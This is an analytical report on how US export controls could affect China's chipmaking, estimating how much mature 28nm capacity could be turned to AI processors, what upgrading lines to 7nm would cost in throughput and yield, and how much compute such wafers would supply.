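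Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, and China has been trying to build lithography machines for years without this extra push. But mature fabs strengthen his argument. A new Chinese immersion machine would probably be slow and unreliable at first, and no fab would choose it over an ASML machine. If 28nm fabs had no alternative, its maker would gain paying customers and could fix the faults while the machine was used to make chips that are easier to produce than 7nm ones.

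The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. If allies miss the deadline, Washington would apply its own controls to their equipment through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that such measures are "unacceptable between partners". ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when President Reagan used sanctions to try to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, then withdrew them within months after the companies' governments told them to continue. According to ChinaTalk, the allies are less likely to resist this time, because they have already let Washington use the rule against smuggling and because the controls threaten particular companies more than national security.

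### Could the machines already in China keep running?

Both versions of the bill apply to servicing of chokepoint tools anywhere in China. This puts existing 28nm capacity at risk as well as new fabs, because immersion machines need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this servicing, all the advanced tools would stop working within a year.

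ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop if ASML left. Most of the engineers are Chinese and live in China, and many work for local subcontractors, so the fabs could hire them directly.

Parts are a harder problem. The excimer laser that supplies an immersion machine's light wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible substitute, and unauthorised copies of many other parts are already on the market. A 28nm fab needs less exact alignment than a 7nm fab, so it might tolerate worse parts, but it would still lose output whenever a machine stood idle. Under the softened servicing rule, much would depend on how many licences Washington granted.

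### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

A new fab also needs hundreds of non-lithography machines, and China is much closer to being self-sufficient in these. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, which is more than enough for 28nm.

| Step | Chinese makers include | Could a 28nm fab do without imports? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | SMEE | Not for layers that need immersion |
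| Etching | AMEC, Naura | Probably |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | Probably, for most films |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | Probably |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse | Only in part |

The judgements on cleaning and inspection are rougher than the others. Chinese suppliers have long been strong in cleaning. Inspection machines have to find tiny defects quickly across a whole wafer, and KLA has led that business for decades. A fab with poorer inspection could still run, but its engineers would take longer to find out why its chips fail.

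At a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026, AMEC launched an etching tool for logic chips at 5nm and below, and Naura showed one for very deep, narrow features, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026). ACM Research said that all its new products were in mass production. The main lithography exhibit was a CFMEE machine that draws patterns without a mask, for chip packaging. SMEE attended, but SiCarrier, whose lithography tools had attracted much attention at the previous year's fair, sent only subsidiaries. SiCarrier's absence is weak evidence of trouble, because a company that expects sanctions has good reason not to show its best work.

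Product launches are weak evidence of how many machines fabs buy. Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market would be better evidence, but they vary widely and seldom separate mature fabs from advanced ones. Even good Chinese machines might be slower than the foreign ones they replace, and ChinaTalk expects Chinese companies would struggle to make enough to replace whole fleets quickly.

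Chinese toolmakers may also need imported parts. The June amendment would direct officials to consider controls on electrostatic chucks (which hold the wafer in place), radio-frequency power generators, optics and lasers, all of which go into chipmaking tools. Both versions of the bill would treat Chinese toolmakers' plants like SMIC's fabs, cutting the plants off from nearly all foreign components. The bill could therefore slow the supply of Chinese etching machines just when Chinese fabs most wanted them.

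The effect on China's expansion would therefore vary by node and company. CanSemi could keep building with a mix of Chinese and foreign tools, because its processes stop at 55nm and need no immersion machines. The same is true of any company that the bill does not name if it builds at 50nm and above, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the world's mature capacity. SMIC would have to rely on Chinese suppliers for much more of its equipment. At 28nm, the most advanced of the main mature nodes and so the most useful for AI processors, new capacity would be limited by the number of immersion machines that Chinese companies had bought before the deadline and could keep working.

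## Which mature-node fabs could be turned to AI processors, and how quickly?

Roughly 4% to 8% of the world's mature capacity could make large AI processors without major new equipment. That is about 360,000 to 720,000 wafers (300mm) a month, of which China has 130,000 to 270,000. A new design would take around two years to reach mass production on those lines, but a foundry that already had a working design and its masks could deliver more chips in about four months. Most of these lines are busy, so the new processors would displace other chips, including some that AI servers need.

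### From 9 million wafers to under one million

Large processors need 300mm lines, so capacity is given here in 300mm wafers. The world's mature-node capacity is about 9 million wafers per month (wpm), and China's is 3.2 to 4.0 million.

Wafer size rules out more than half of mature-node capacity. Toolmakers build immersion lithography machines only for 300mm wafers, so 200mm lines rarely go below 90nm. A 28nm chip fits at least eight times as many transistors per unit area as a 90nm chip. SEMI's forecast for 300mm fabs implies a world total of 9.1 million wafers per month in 2025. Memory took up about 3.6 million of that and logic finer than 20nm another 1.6 million, which leaves 3.9 million for mature nodes. The same subtraction gives China up to 2.1 million, but applying its share of all mature capacity to the world figure would give 1.4 million.

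Lines at 55nm, 65nm and 90nm also use 300mm wafers, but their transistors are too sparse for a useful AI processor. Only the lines between 20nm and 45nm are worth considering, and their capacity is roughly 2.4 million wpm, based on SEMI's node bands. SEMI China puts China's share of capacity between 22nm and 40nm at 37%. If China has the same share of the 20nm to 45nm range, its capacity there is about 0.9 million wpm.

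This is probably too high. The 300mm lines of SMIC, Hua Hong, Nexchip and CanSemi add up to only about 740,000 wpm at all nodes, and CanSemi makes nothing finer than 55nm. Foreign-owned and smaller fabs account for some of the difference. Much of the rest is probably because SEMI records only one node per fab.

Many lines at the right node have the wrong manufacturing process for AI processors. An AI processor consists largely of small, fast transistors for arithmetic and of SRAM cells, tiny memory circuits that hold data nearby, with many layers of metal wiring on top. Display drivers need transistors that withstand higher voltages, image sensors need light-sensitive pixels, and power chips need large switches and thick metal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*, UMC runs separate 28nm processes for logic, high-voltage and embedded-flash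 chips, and makes over 90% of the small-panel display drivers produced at that node.

Chinese companies have put much of their new capacity into these specialised processes. Evertiq's *China to boost its mature process capacity* cites TrendForce's finding that the expansion mainly targets display drivers, image sensors and power parts. TechInsights' *Top-Tier 300mm Fabs Ramp Up Wafer Capacity in 2025* (2025) reports that SMIC and Hua Hong dominate logic, while Nexchip, UNT, Silan and CR Micro are expanding in power, analog and specialty chips. A post on the SemiWiki forum describes a Nexchip fab heading for 100,000 wpm at 55nm and 40nm, with a focus on image sensors. If that is right, SEMI would count the fab at 40nm even though it could not make a processor.

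Nobody publishes how much of the 2.4 million wpm runs a logic process. By the OECD's count, about a quarter of the fabs that can make mature logic make nothing else, so a quarter is a reasonable low estimate. Half is a reasonable high estimate, because many mixed fabs can move wafers from one process to another. This range gives 0.6 to 1.2 million wpm of logic capacity worldwide.

Finally, integrated device manufacturers keep some of these lines for their own chips. The table assigns 60% of the remaining capacity to foundries, both in China and worldwide, because CSIS puts their share of China's mature capacity at 60%. Worldwide, integrated device manufacturers own more than 40% of mature capacity, but much of that is power and analog lines, which the earlier steps already excluded.

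| What remains after removing | World (million 300mm wpm) | China (million 300mm wpm) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all mature capacity) | 8.7–9.7 | 3.2–4.0 |
| Wafers smaller than 300mm | 3.9 | 1.4–2.1 |
| Nodes coarser than 45nm | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Lines without a suitable logic process | 0.6–1.2 | 0.22–0.45 |
| Integrated device manufacturers | 0.36–0.72 | 0.13–0.27 |

The table includes capacity that customers have reserved under long-term contracts. A private buyer would have to wait for those contracts to end or pay the customers to give up their reservations. A government could override the contracts and could also commandeer an integrated device manufacturer's line, so the 60% matters more to a company looking for wafers than to Beijing.

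Figures from individual foundries support the lower half of the range. TSMC was starting about 150,000 wafers a month at 28nm in June 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Cuts 28nm Output by Over 25% Since Early 2026* (2026). UMC has a total capacity of just over 400,000 wafers a month and earns about 35% of its wafer revenue from 22nm and 28nm. It can therefore process at most about 140,000 a month at those nodes, and probably fewer, because these wafers sell for more than its average wafer. Together, the two companies account for up to about 290,000 a month. If China has 31% of 28nm foundry capacity, as Liang forecasts for 2027, and TSMC and UMC have the rest, the world total would be about 420,000 and China's share about 130,000. GlobalFoundries and Samsung also make 28nm chips, so the total would be somewhat higher.

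China's share will grow. The OECD lists 360,000 wpm of mature logic capacity that companies are planning or building in China, three times as much as in Japan and Germany combined. It lists none in Taiwan, the United States or South Korea. Not all of the Chinese capacity will be at 28nm or 40nm, but new lines have few customers to displace, so a government that wanted AI processors would do well to start with them. Nexchip's next fab is the obvious candidate, although the company's 28nm logic process is new and it has little experience making large processors.

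### From a design to finished processors

Engineers first describe the processor's logic in code and simulate it until it behaves correctly. They then turn it into a physical layout using the foundry's process design kit, a set of files that specify how the transistors behave, how closely wires can run and how each SRAM cell is arranged.

Every foundry has its own design kit. A layout for TSMC's 28nm process would break SMIC's design rules, so engineers would have to redo it, though they could keep most of the logic. They would also need versions of the circuits that connect the processor to memory and other chips made for SMIC's process. Outside suppliers sell these circuits ready-made for popular processes, but a new process may not have them yet. Using all of China's suitable lines would therefore require a separate layout for each foundry, and perhaps more than one where a foundry runs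 several 28nm processes. SMIC has two, according to Tom's Hardware, one with metal gates and one with an older type of gate.

At tape-out, the foundry orders the masks, the patterned plates through which the lithography machine projects each layer. It runs trial wafers, and engineers test the chips and correct any faults, which can require new masks and another trial. During the ramp that follows, the foundry raises output while improving the yield. This is harder for a large processor than for the small chips these lines usually make. A particle that ruins one of several thousand microcontrollers on a wafer could ruin one of about 70 processors, unless the designers have included spare circuits.

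A packaging plant then mounts and tests the chips. It can reuse an ordinary process if the processor works with standard memory chips on the circuit board. Stacked high-bandwidth memory would need an interposer and a much scarcer kind of packaging.

Going from logic design to mass production takes about two years, judging from two published figures. *Defying Moore*, a study in Communications of the ACM that argues for making AI chips at 12nm, gives about 18 months as the typical time from logic design to a working chip. TrendForce estimates nearly a year from tape-out to mass production. The two periods overlap by five or six months. The times for each step below are rough estimates that fit these totals.

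| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Logic design | 6–8 months |
| Layout for one foundry's process | 4–6 months |
| Masks | 1 month |
| Trial wafers | 2–3 months |
| Testing and small corrections | 2 months |
| Ramp | 4–5 months |
| Packaging and final tests | 1 month per batch |

The 18-month figure is for advanced nodes. A 28nm chip has simpler layout rules and fewer masks, so an experienced team might finish a few months sooner, but a team new to the foundry could easily use up the time saved.

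The delay depends more on how far along the processor's design is than on which fab makes it. If another foundry already makes the processor, engineers could skip most of the logic design and reach mass production in about a year and a half. If the chosen foundry already makes it, the foundry can start more wafers immediately and deliver finished chips about four months later, provided the packaging plant can keep up. A government that feared losing its supply of advanced chips could cut the delay from two years to a few months by paying for designs, masks and a small production run in advance. This would cost little compared with building a fab.

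Even then, some lines would be slow to change over. CSIS says foundries find it difficult to switch production lines quickly, while the OECD suggests that fabs with several processes can shift their product mix as the market changes. Both can be true, because a fab that already runs a logic process can put more of its wafers through it, up to the capacity of whichever machine that process uses most, while a fab without one has to develop it first.

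### What mature fabs already make for AI servers

Mature-node lines already make chips that support the processors in AI servers. Power management chips supply the low, steady voltages that the processors need. A baseboard management controller, which is a small computer, monitors temperatures and lets staff restart the server remotely. Some newer systems also put photonic chips next to the processor.

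Tom's Hardware says the power chips typically come from 28–55nm processes, but TrendForce finds that power chips still depend largely on 200mm wafers, which means 90nm or coarser. TrendForce's account is more convincing for most of them, since even the power processes Tom's Hardware lists for UMC and GlobalFoundries go no finer than 40nm. Redirecting 28nm lines would therefore take few power chips away from AI servers, though the supply of controllers and networking chips is more at risk.

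The silicon interposer is the mature-node part closest to the processor. Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026) describes it as a small layer of silicon between a chip and its package that holds the wires for signals and power. It also links an AI processor to the memory stacks beside it. An interposer needs fine wiring but no fast transistors, so an old production line can make one.

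TSMC has been converting some of its mature-node capacity to advanced packaging and 4nm production. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, estimates that the company's 28nm wafer starts fell from about 200,000 a month early in 2026 to 150,000 in June. Some of that capacity went to interposers, and TSMC is also re-equipping part of the 28nm site for 4nm. Lai (2026), in *TSMC to Cut Fab14 Mature-Node Capacity by 15%-20%*, reports that the company will cut 300mm mature capacity at Fab 14 by 15–20% by 2028 and give space and equipment to advanced packaging.

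TSMC is also buying interposers from a competitor, GlobalFoundries, which announced a $2 billion agreement on 8 October 2026 to make them at its fab in Malta, New York. The agreement runs for an initial five years and covers interposers with deep trench capacitors, which store charge in narrow holes in the silicon to keep the voltage steady. Volume production will begin to ramp up in the first half of 2028, according to Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries reaches agreement to establish U.S.-based supply of silicon interposers*. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, even though an interposer is much simpler than a processor and TSMC knows exactly what it wants. GlobalFoundries also has to add equipment, which an existing logic line might not need, but the wait is still a reason not to expect a quick conversion.

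In *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, Liang (2026) sees making such parts as a large new market for mature-node capacity. TSMC's choices suggest that a company with access to advanced processors can contribute more to AI by using an old line to make interposers than by using it to make processors. A country without that access would gain much less from interposers, because it would have few advanced processors to put on them.

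### What diverting the wafers would cost

The wafers themselves are cheap. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC cut its 28nm price from about $2,500 to $1,500 per wafer early in 2025, then raised it by roughly 10% later that year. At $1,650 each, 100,000 wafers a month would cost about $2 billion a year. The larger cost would fall on companies that could no longer finish their products for lack of a chip.

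The shortage of 2020 to 2022 showed how this happens. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. When car sales recovered, that capacity was no longer free. A car that needs 1,700 chips usually cannot leave the factory if one is missing. Even with fabs running at full capacity, carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned, often because they lacked a part that cost a few dollars.

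Suppose a government diverted 10,000 wafers a month from making 10-square-millimetre microcontrollers. A 300mm wafer yields about 6,500 working chips of that size, so the loss would be 65 million chips a month. If each car used 50, that would be enough for 1.3 million cars, about a sixth of the world's monthly production. This is close to a worst case, because carmakers would outbid makers of cheaper goods for the remaining chips, and many automotive microcontrollers come from coarser nodes.

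A planned diversion could do less damage than the 2021 shortage if the government started with phone and cheap consumer chips and gave buyers time to build up stocks. But a diversion would reduce supply, whereas in 2021 fabs were making more chips than ever and could not keep up with demand. Customers who lost their production slots could not quickly move to another foundry, especially makers of cars and medical devices, which face strict approval rules.

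Some fabs outside China could switch to AI processors with less disruption to other products. UMC ran at 79% of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which left about 80,000 wafers per month idle across all its nodes. Orders leaving TSMC have since been filling that idle capacity. China's two largest foundries have almost none to spare. If SMIC switched to AI processors, most of the phones, cars and appliances left unfinished for lack of chips would be Chinese, because SMIC sells mainly to Chinese customers.

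## Could lines built for 28nm be upgraded to make 7nm chips?

A fab can upgrade a 28nm line to make 7nm chips, but the work is slow and the line would then process only about a quarter as many wafers. The Hua Hong group is trying this at a Shanghai plant that makes 22nm and 28nm chips. It aimed for just a few thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC has shipped 7nm-class chips since 2022 without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, yet Chinese chip designers still cannot get enough of its wafers. Precise immersion machines, inspection tools and engineers who know how to raise the yield are scarce.

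### Printing finer lines with the same machine

An immersion machine blurs lines together if they are too close. ITRS (2015), the chip industry's technology roadmap, puts the limit for a single exposure at roughly one line every 80nm (a half-pitch of 40nm). The finest lines in N+3, SMIC's newest 7nm-class process, repeat about every 32nm.

Multi-patterning gets around this limit by building one layer in several passes. The most direct method splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, then prints the rest in the gaps. If the second set is even a few nanometres out of place, some wires may touch and ruin the chip.

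For the finest lines, fabs can use a method that needs less alignment:

1. The immersion machine prints a row of ridges at twice the spacing of the final lines.
2. A deposition tool coats the ridges with a thin film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the sides of the ridges.
4. The fab removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge was, and they serve as the stencil for the final lines.

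This halves the spacing, to as little as 40nm, and a second round, called quadruple patterning, halves it again. According to *EUV lithography*, an article from the Belgian chip research centre imec, quadruple patterning needs only one lithography step to create the lines, plus extra deposition and etching. But the lines come out unbroken, so the fab has to make further exposures to cut the gaps a circuit needs.

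In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3. Their measurements suggest that SMIC used quadruple patterning for the transistor fins and the lowest wiring layer, and double patterning for the next two wiring layers. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, a comparable process that, unlike N+3, uses EUV.

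### Fewer wafers from the same machines

ASML once counted 34 lithography steps for a 7nm chip made with immersion machines and nine with EUV alone, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. If EUV prints each layer in one exposure, each of those nine layers takes nearly four immersion exposures on average. The count predates 7nm production and SMIC's figure will differ, but it is good enough for an example.

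Suppose a 28nm chip also has nine layers that each need one immersion exposure. A fab has four immersion machines that can each make 90,000 exposures a month, so together they can make 360,000.

- At 28nm, the fab can process 360,000 ÷ 9 = 40,000 wafers a month.
- At 7nm, it can process 360,000 ÷ 34 = about 10,600.

The fab would need about 15 immersion machines instead of four to keep processing 40,000 wafers. With four, the upgrade would raise total computing power only if each 7nm wafer supplied almost four times as much as a 28nm wafer. The denser transistors could probably provide that, and they also use less energy, but a poor yield could eliminate the gain.

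China's suitable 28nm-class foundry lines can process between 130,000 and 270,000 wafers a month. On the same assumptions, upgrading all of them to 7nm would reduce that capacity to between 34,000 and 71,000 wafers a month.

Yield is likely to fall because every extra exposure is another chance for error. If each exposure ruined 1% of the chips, 91% would survive nine exposures and only 71% would survive 34. Better alignment reduces these losses, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* notes that ASML cannot sell China its most accurate machines.

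### What a 28nm line lacks

| What 7nm production needs | Why a 28nm line falls short | How scarce it is in China |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | It has too few, and they may align too poorly | Very scarce |
| Etching and deposition tools | FinFETs need tall, narrow fins, and multi-patterning adds many steps | Less scarce, as Chinese tools improve |
| Inspection and measurement tools | Smaller defects matter, and more steps need checking | Scarce |
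| Process knowledge | Engineers need new recipes for most of the critical steps | Scarce, but spreading |
| Cleanroom space | Each wafer visits more machines | Probably not scarce |

Etching fins is demanding, and a planar 28nm line does not have to do it. Ahmad and Wagner measured the fins at about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide. Fins etched too thin are fragile, and tapered fins make the transistors vary.

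SMIC had trouble getting these tools. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes a CSIS report in which industry sources said that three other Chinese fabs, one of them Huawei's, had legally bought the etching, deposition and inspection equipment SMIC needed. Two of the fabs had told American suppliers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14nm. Chinese etching and deposition tools have since come close to the required standard, so inspection tools are now the hardest of the three to get.

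Immersion machines are harder still. heise online judged in March 2026 that Chinese lithography machines were suitable only down to 28nm. In July, DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) mentioned reports that a Chinese immersion machine had entered mass production. Even a machine good only for 28nm would help, because fabs could use it for the easier layers and keep their ASML machines for 7nm. But fabs would need many of them, and getting from a first production model to that volume would take time.

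For now, upgrades depend on the ASML machines already in China. In *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, Yu (2026) thinks China could catch up in chips sooner than in the machines that print them. To do so, Chinese fabs would have to get far more good chips out of imported equipment than they do today.

A company that buys the equipment to make 7nm chips still needs the know-how to use it. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that when SMIC wanted to repeat its Shanghai process in Beijing, its co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song acted as chief technical adviser. If SMIC needed its top engineer to copy its own process, an outsider starting from a 28nm line will need a lot of help.

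Space is probably the smallest obstacle to an upgrade. Chinese foundries often build fab shells before they can fill them with equipment, and TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC is considering adding equipment to its existing fabs. That equipment would be for mature chips, though, so it would not relieve the shortage at 7nm.

### How much SMIC makes

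SMIC's second-generation 7nm process, N+2, allowed Huawei to return to high-end phones in 2023, after US controls had cut it off from TSMC. Fortune's *US chipmaking gear helped make chip in Huawei Mate 60 Pro phone* (2024) reported that China still relied on foreign equipment. Huawei uses the next process, N+3, for phone chips and its newest Ascend AI processors.

SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity, and outside estimates differ by a factor of two or three:

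| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia | Under 20,000 | China's current output of advanced chips |
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
| Wccftech, quoting CSIS | 50,000 | SMIC's 7nm target for the end of 2025 |

The middle row comes from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, which calls its figures conservative. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 for China's capacity at "22nm/28nm nodes and below". That range cannot include 28nm itself, because China has far more capacity there. It may cover all nodes finer than 22nm, in which case the figure for 7nm would be lower still.

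The estimates differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure output, and a new line takes months to fill. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* relayed an August 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, so the true number has probably been changing quickly too.

Yield is just as uncertain, and the figures mean little without the size of the die, which is the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. CSIS gave SMIC's yield as 20% for the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI, a research group, uses 70% for a phone chip in its study of Huawei's roadmap. The two are compatible. If defects fall evenly across a wafer and 70% of 137mm² phone dies work, the yield for a die of area A is 0.7 raised to the power A ÷ 137:

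| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137mm² | 70% | About 320 |
| Ascend 950 (two per processor) | 400mm² | 35% | About 50 |
| Ascend 910C (two per processor) | 665mm² | 18% | About 14 |

The 70% is Epoch AI's assumption, but the table shows why Huawei shrank its AI dies. One wafer would yield enough dies for about 25 of the newer processors, compared with seven of the older ones.

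Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, including 1.07 million of the 950 series and 430,000 of the 910C. At the yields above, that would take roughly 9,000 wafers a month, or fewer if some of the 910C dies came from Huawei's stockpile of TSMC silicon. Chips for 40 million phones would take another 10,000 a month. Huawei alone would then use almost all the wafers in Nikkei Asia's estimate, but only about a third of the 60,000 in SemiAnalysis's. The competition for SMIC's wafers is easier to explain if the lower estimate is closer to the true figure.

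In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described this capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Central and local governments help decide who gets it. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei receives the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head and Sugon, then smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

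More 7nm wafers would do little for Huawei, which gets first priority on them, until its supply of high-bandwidth memory grows. Epoch AI finds that this memory limits Huawei's output, and that Chinese-made stacks would be enough for only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips. All 1.5 million together equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. This comparison uses 8-bit precision for the newer Ascends and 16-bit for the 910C. More wafers could still help a designer willing to use slower, ordinary memory.

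### Why the shortage persists

China has several times as much capacity at 28nm as at 7nm, even though customers are waiting for 7nm wafers and the government wants that demand met. If upgrading 28nm lines were easy, the gap should have narrowed considerably in the four years since SMIC's first 7nm chips.

China may have reasons besides difficulty for not converting its 28nm lines. The lines are full and profitable, so converting one means turning away paying customers, and the memory shortage makes extra AI dies less valuable. But the state already decides which designers get 7nm wafers, and it could order a conversion if it thought one would work quickly. The shortage of 7nm wafers is therefore fairly good evidence that tools and yield are holding China back more than a lack of money or will.

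China wants to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, up from under 20,000, and one of Nikkei Asia's sources described an ambition to add 500,000 more by 2030. At nine immersion exposures per 28nm wafer and 34 per 7nm wafer, the first increase of 80,000 would need the immersion machines used for about 300,000 28nm wafers a month. That is more than the capacity of all the suitable foundry lines in China. Beijing could also take machines from display-driver and image-sensor lines, if those machines align well enough. Conversion alone cannot meet the 2030 ambition, because the extra 500,000 would need the machines used for 1.9 million 28nm wafers a month, about twice the highest estimate of China's total capacity between 20nm and 45nm.

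Much of the effort is going into new plants. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan, aims to make chips finer than 10nm, and PengXinWei runs pilot lines for Huawei. The Financial Times reported that three plants dedicated to Huawei could together exceed SMIC's 7nm capacity, although Huawei denied planning its own plants.

### Hua Hong's attempt

The clearest test of an upgrade is at Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai. *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, reports that the group's Huali business began developing a 7nm process there in 2025, working with Huawei and with research support from SiCarrier. Biren, an AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC in 2023, was using the line for a tape-out.

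SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali on government orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Even with working 22nm and 28nm lines, the licensed processes and Huawei's engineers, Huali expected to need about two years to reach a few thousand wafers a month. A foundry without that help would surely take longer.

Whether Huali met its goal is unclear. In August, James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. Hua Hong's listed company now owns 97.5% of Huali Microelectronics, according to Chen's *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (2026), but its results may not show whether Huali met the goal. The listed company's finest established process is 40nm, which suggests that Fab 6 stayed with the parent group.

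Other mature foundries are further behind. Nexchip is researching a 22nm process, for instance, which is a smaller step than FinFETs.

### Stopping at 14nm

Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has proposed making logic at 14nm, which needs less multi-patterning than 7nm, and bonding it directly to 18nm DRAM. Upgrading a 28nm line to 14nm would still require FinFETs, and tools for 14nm logic fall under the same US limits as tools for 7nm.

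The bonding technique, called hybrid bonding, joins copper pads on one chip to copper pads on the other without solder. The connections can cover the whole face of the chip instead of running out through its edges, so data travels a shorter distance and much more data can move at once. The design's main attraction for China is that it could work without high-bandwidth memory.

Wei claims his design performs 120 trillion operations a second (TFLOPS) at about 60 watts, or 2 TFLOPS per watt. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* found no evidence that the device exists or that China could build it, and noted that Wei didn't specify the numerical precision of the operations. It compared his figure with 8.33 TFLOPS per watt for Nvidia's B200, but the B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits the B200 is roughly a quarter as efficient,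 so if Wei meant 16 bits, his design would about match it.

Wei's device would also be very small, with about one-twentieth of a B200's throughput at 16 bits. Wei reportedly said that his design beats Nvidia's older A100, but TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* points out that the A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS, so the claim could be true only of efficiency.

Parts of the plan are realistic. China's YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in flash memory, and most of the bonding tools are outside US controls, according to Epoch AI. But AI processors run hotter than flash and tolerate fewer defects, and a bad bond can waste both the logic and the memory attached to it. Huawei's own version stacks logic on logic. The company is starting with small phone chips and does not plan to use the method in an Ascend AI chip until 2030.

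## How much AI compute would redirected 28nm wafers yield?

One 28nm wafer would yield about six H100-equivalents of peak 8-bit arithmetic if it carried chips like Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It would yield about three at 16-bit precision, and little more than one by memory bandwidth, which matters more for large language models. Redirecting 100,000 wafers a month would add about 1.8 million H100-equivalents a quarter by the peak 8-bit measure, roughly a fifth of what the world was buying in late 2026. The chips from each year of that production would need about 23 gigawatts (GW) of data centres.

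### Google's first TPU

The TPU is a good benchmark because it is a 28nm AI chip that Google ran in its data centres from 2015. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google projected in 2013 that its data centres would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, less than the two years typical for a new 28nm processor, partly by leaving out energy-saving features and faster memory.

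A neural network's computation is mostly multiplication and addition using stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference uses them to answer requests. The TPU does only inference, and it uses 8-bit whole numbers instead of the floating-point numbers common in training. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, so a small chip made on an old node can do a lot of arithmetic.

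The main part of the TPU is a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 units, each able to do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 700 million cycles a second, that gives 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second. Each unit passes numbers to its neighbour, so the chip rarely has to fetch them from its large on-chip memory, which would use far more energy than the arithmetic.

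| | Google's first TPU | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Node | 28nm | 5nm class |
| Die area | At most about 331mm² | 814mm² |
| Peak 8-bit operations a second | 92 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Peak 16-bit operations a second | 23 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Memory | 8 GiB | 80 GB |
| Rated power | 75W | 700W |

The die area of 331mm² is an upper limit, because Google's slides on the chip, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe it only as less than half the size of a 662mm² Intel processor. If the TPU was smaller, more of them would fit on a wafer.

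The H100 figures are for the version that Nvidia sells for large servers. Nvidia rounds its bandwidth to 3 TB/s. It also advertises twice as many operations a second as the table gives, but the chip reaches that rate only when half the weights are zero in a set pattern. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by the lower, "dense" 8-bit figure, so this estimate does too, which makes one H100-equivalent about 21.5 TPUs.

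### From a chip to a wafer

The number of dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately:

dies = π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300mm wafer and a 331mm² die, the formula gives 213.6 − 36.6 = 177 dies.

Some of them will have defects. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the Poisson formula gives the yield:

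yield = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A well-run 28nm line might have 0.1, and the die covers 3.31cm², so the yield is e^(−0.331), or 72%. That leaves about 127 working chips.

| Measure | 127 TPUs | One H100 | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
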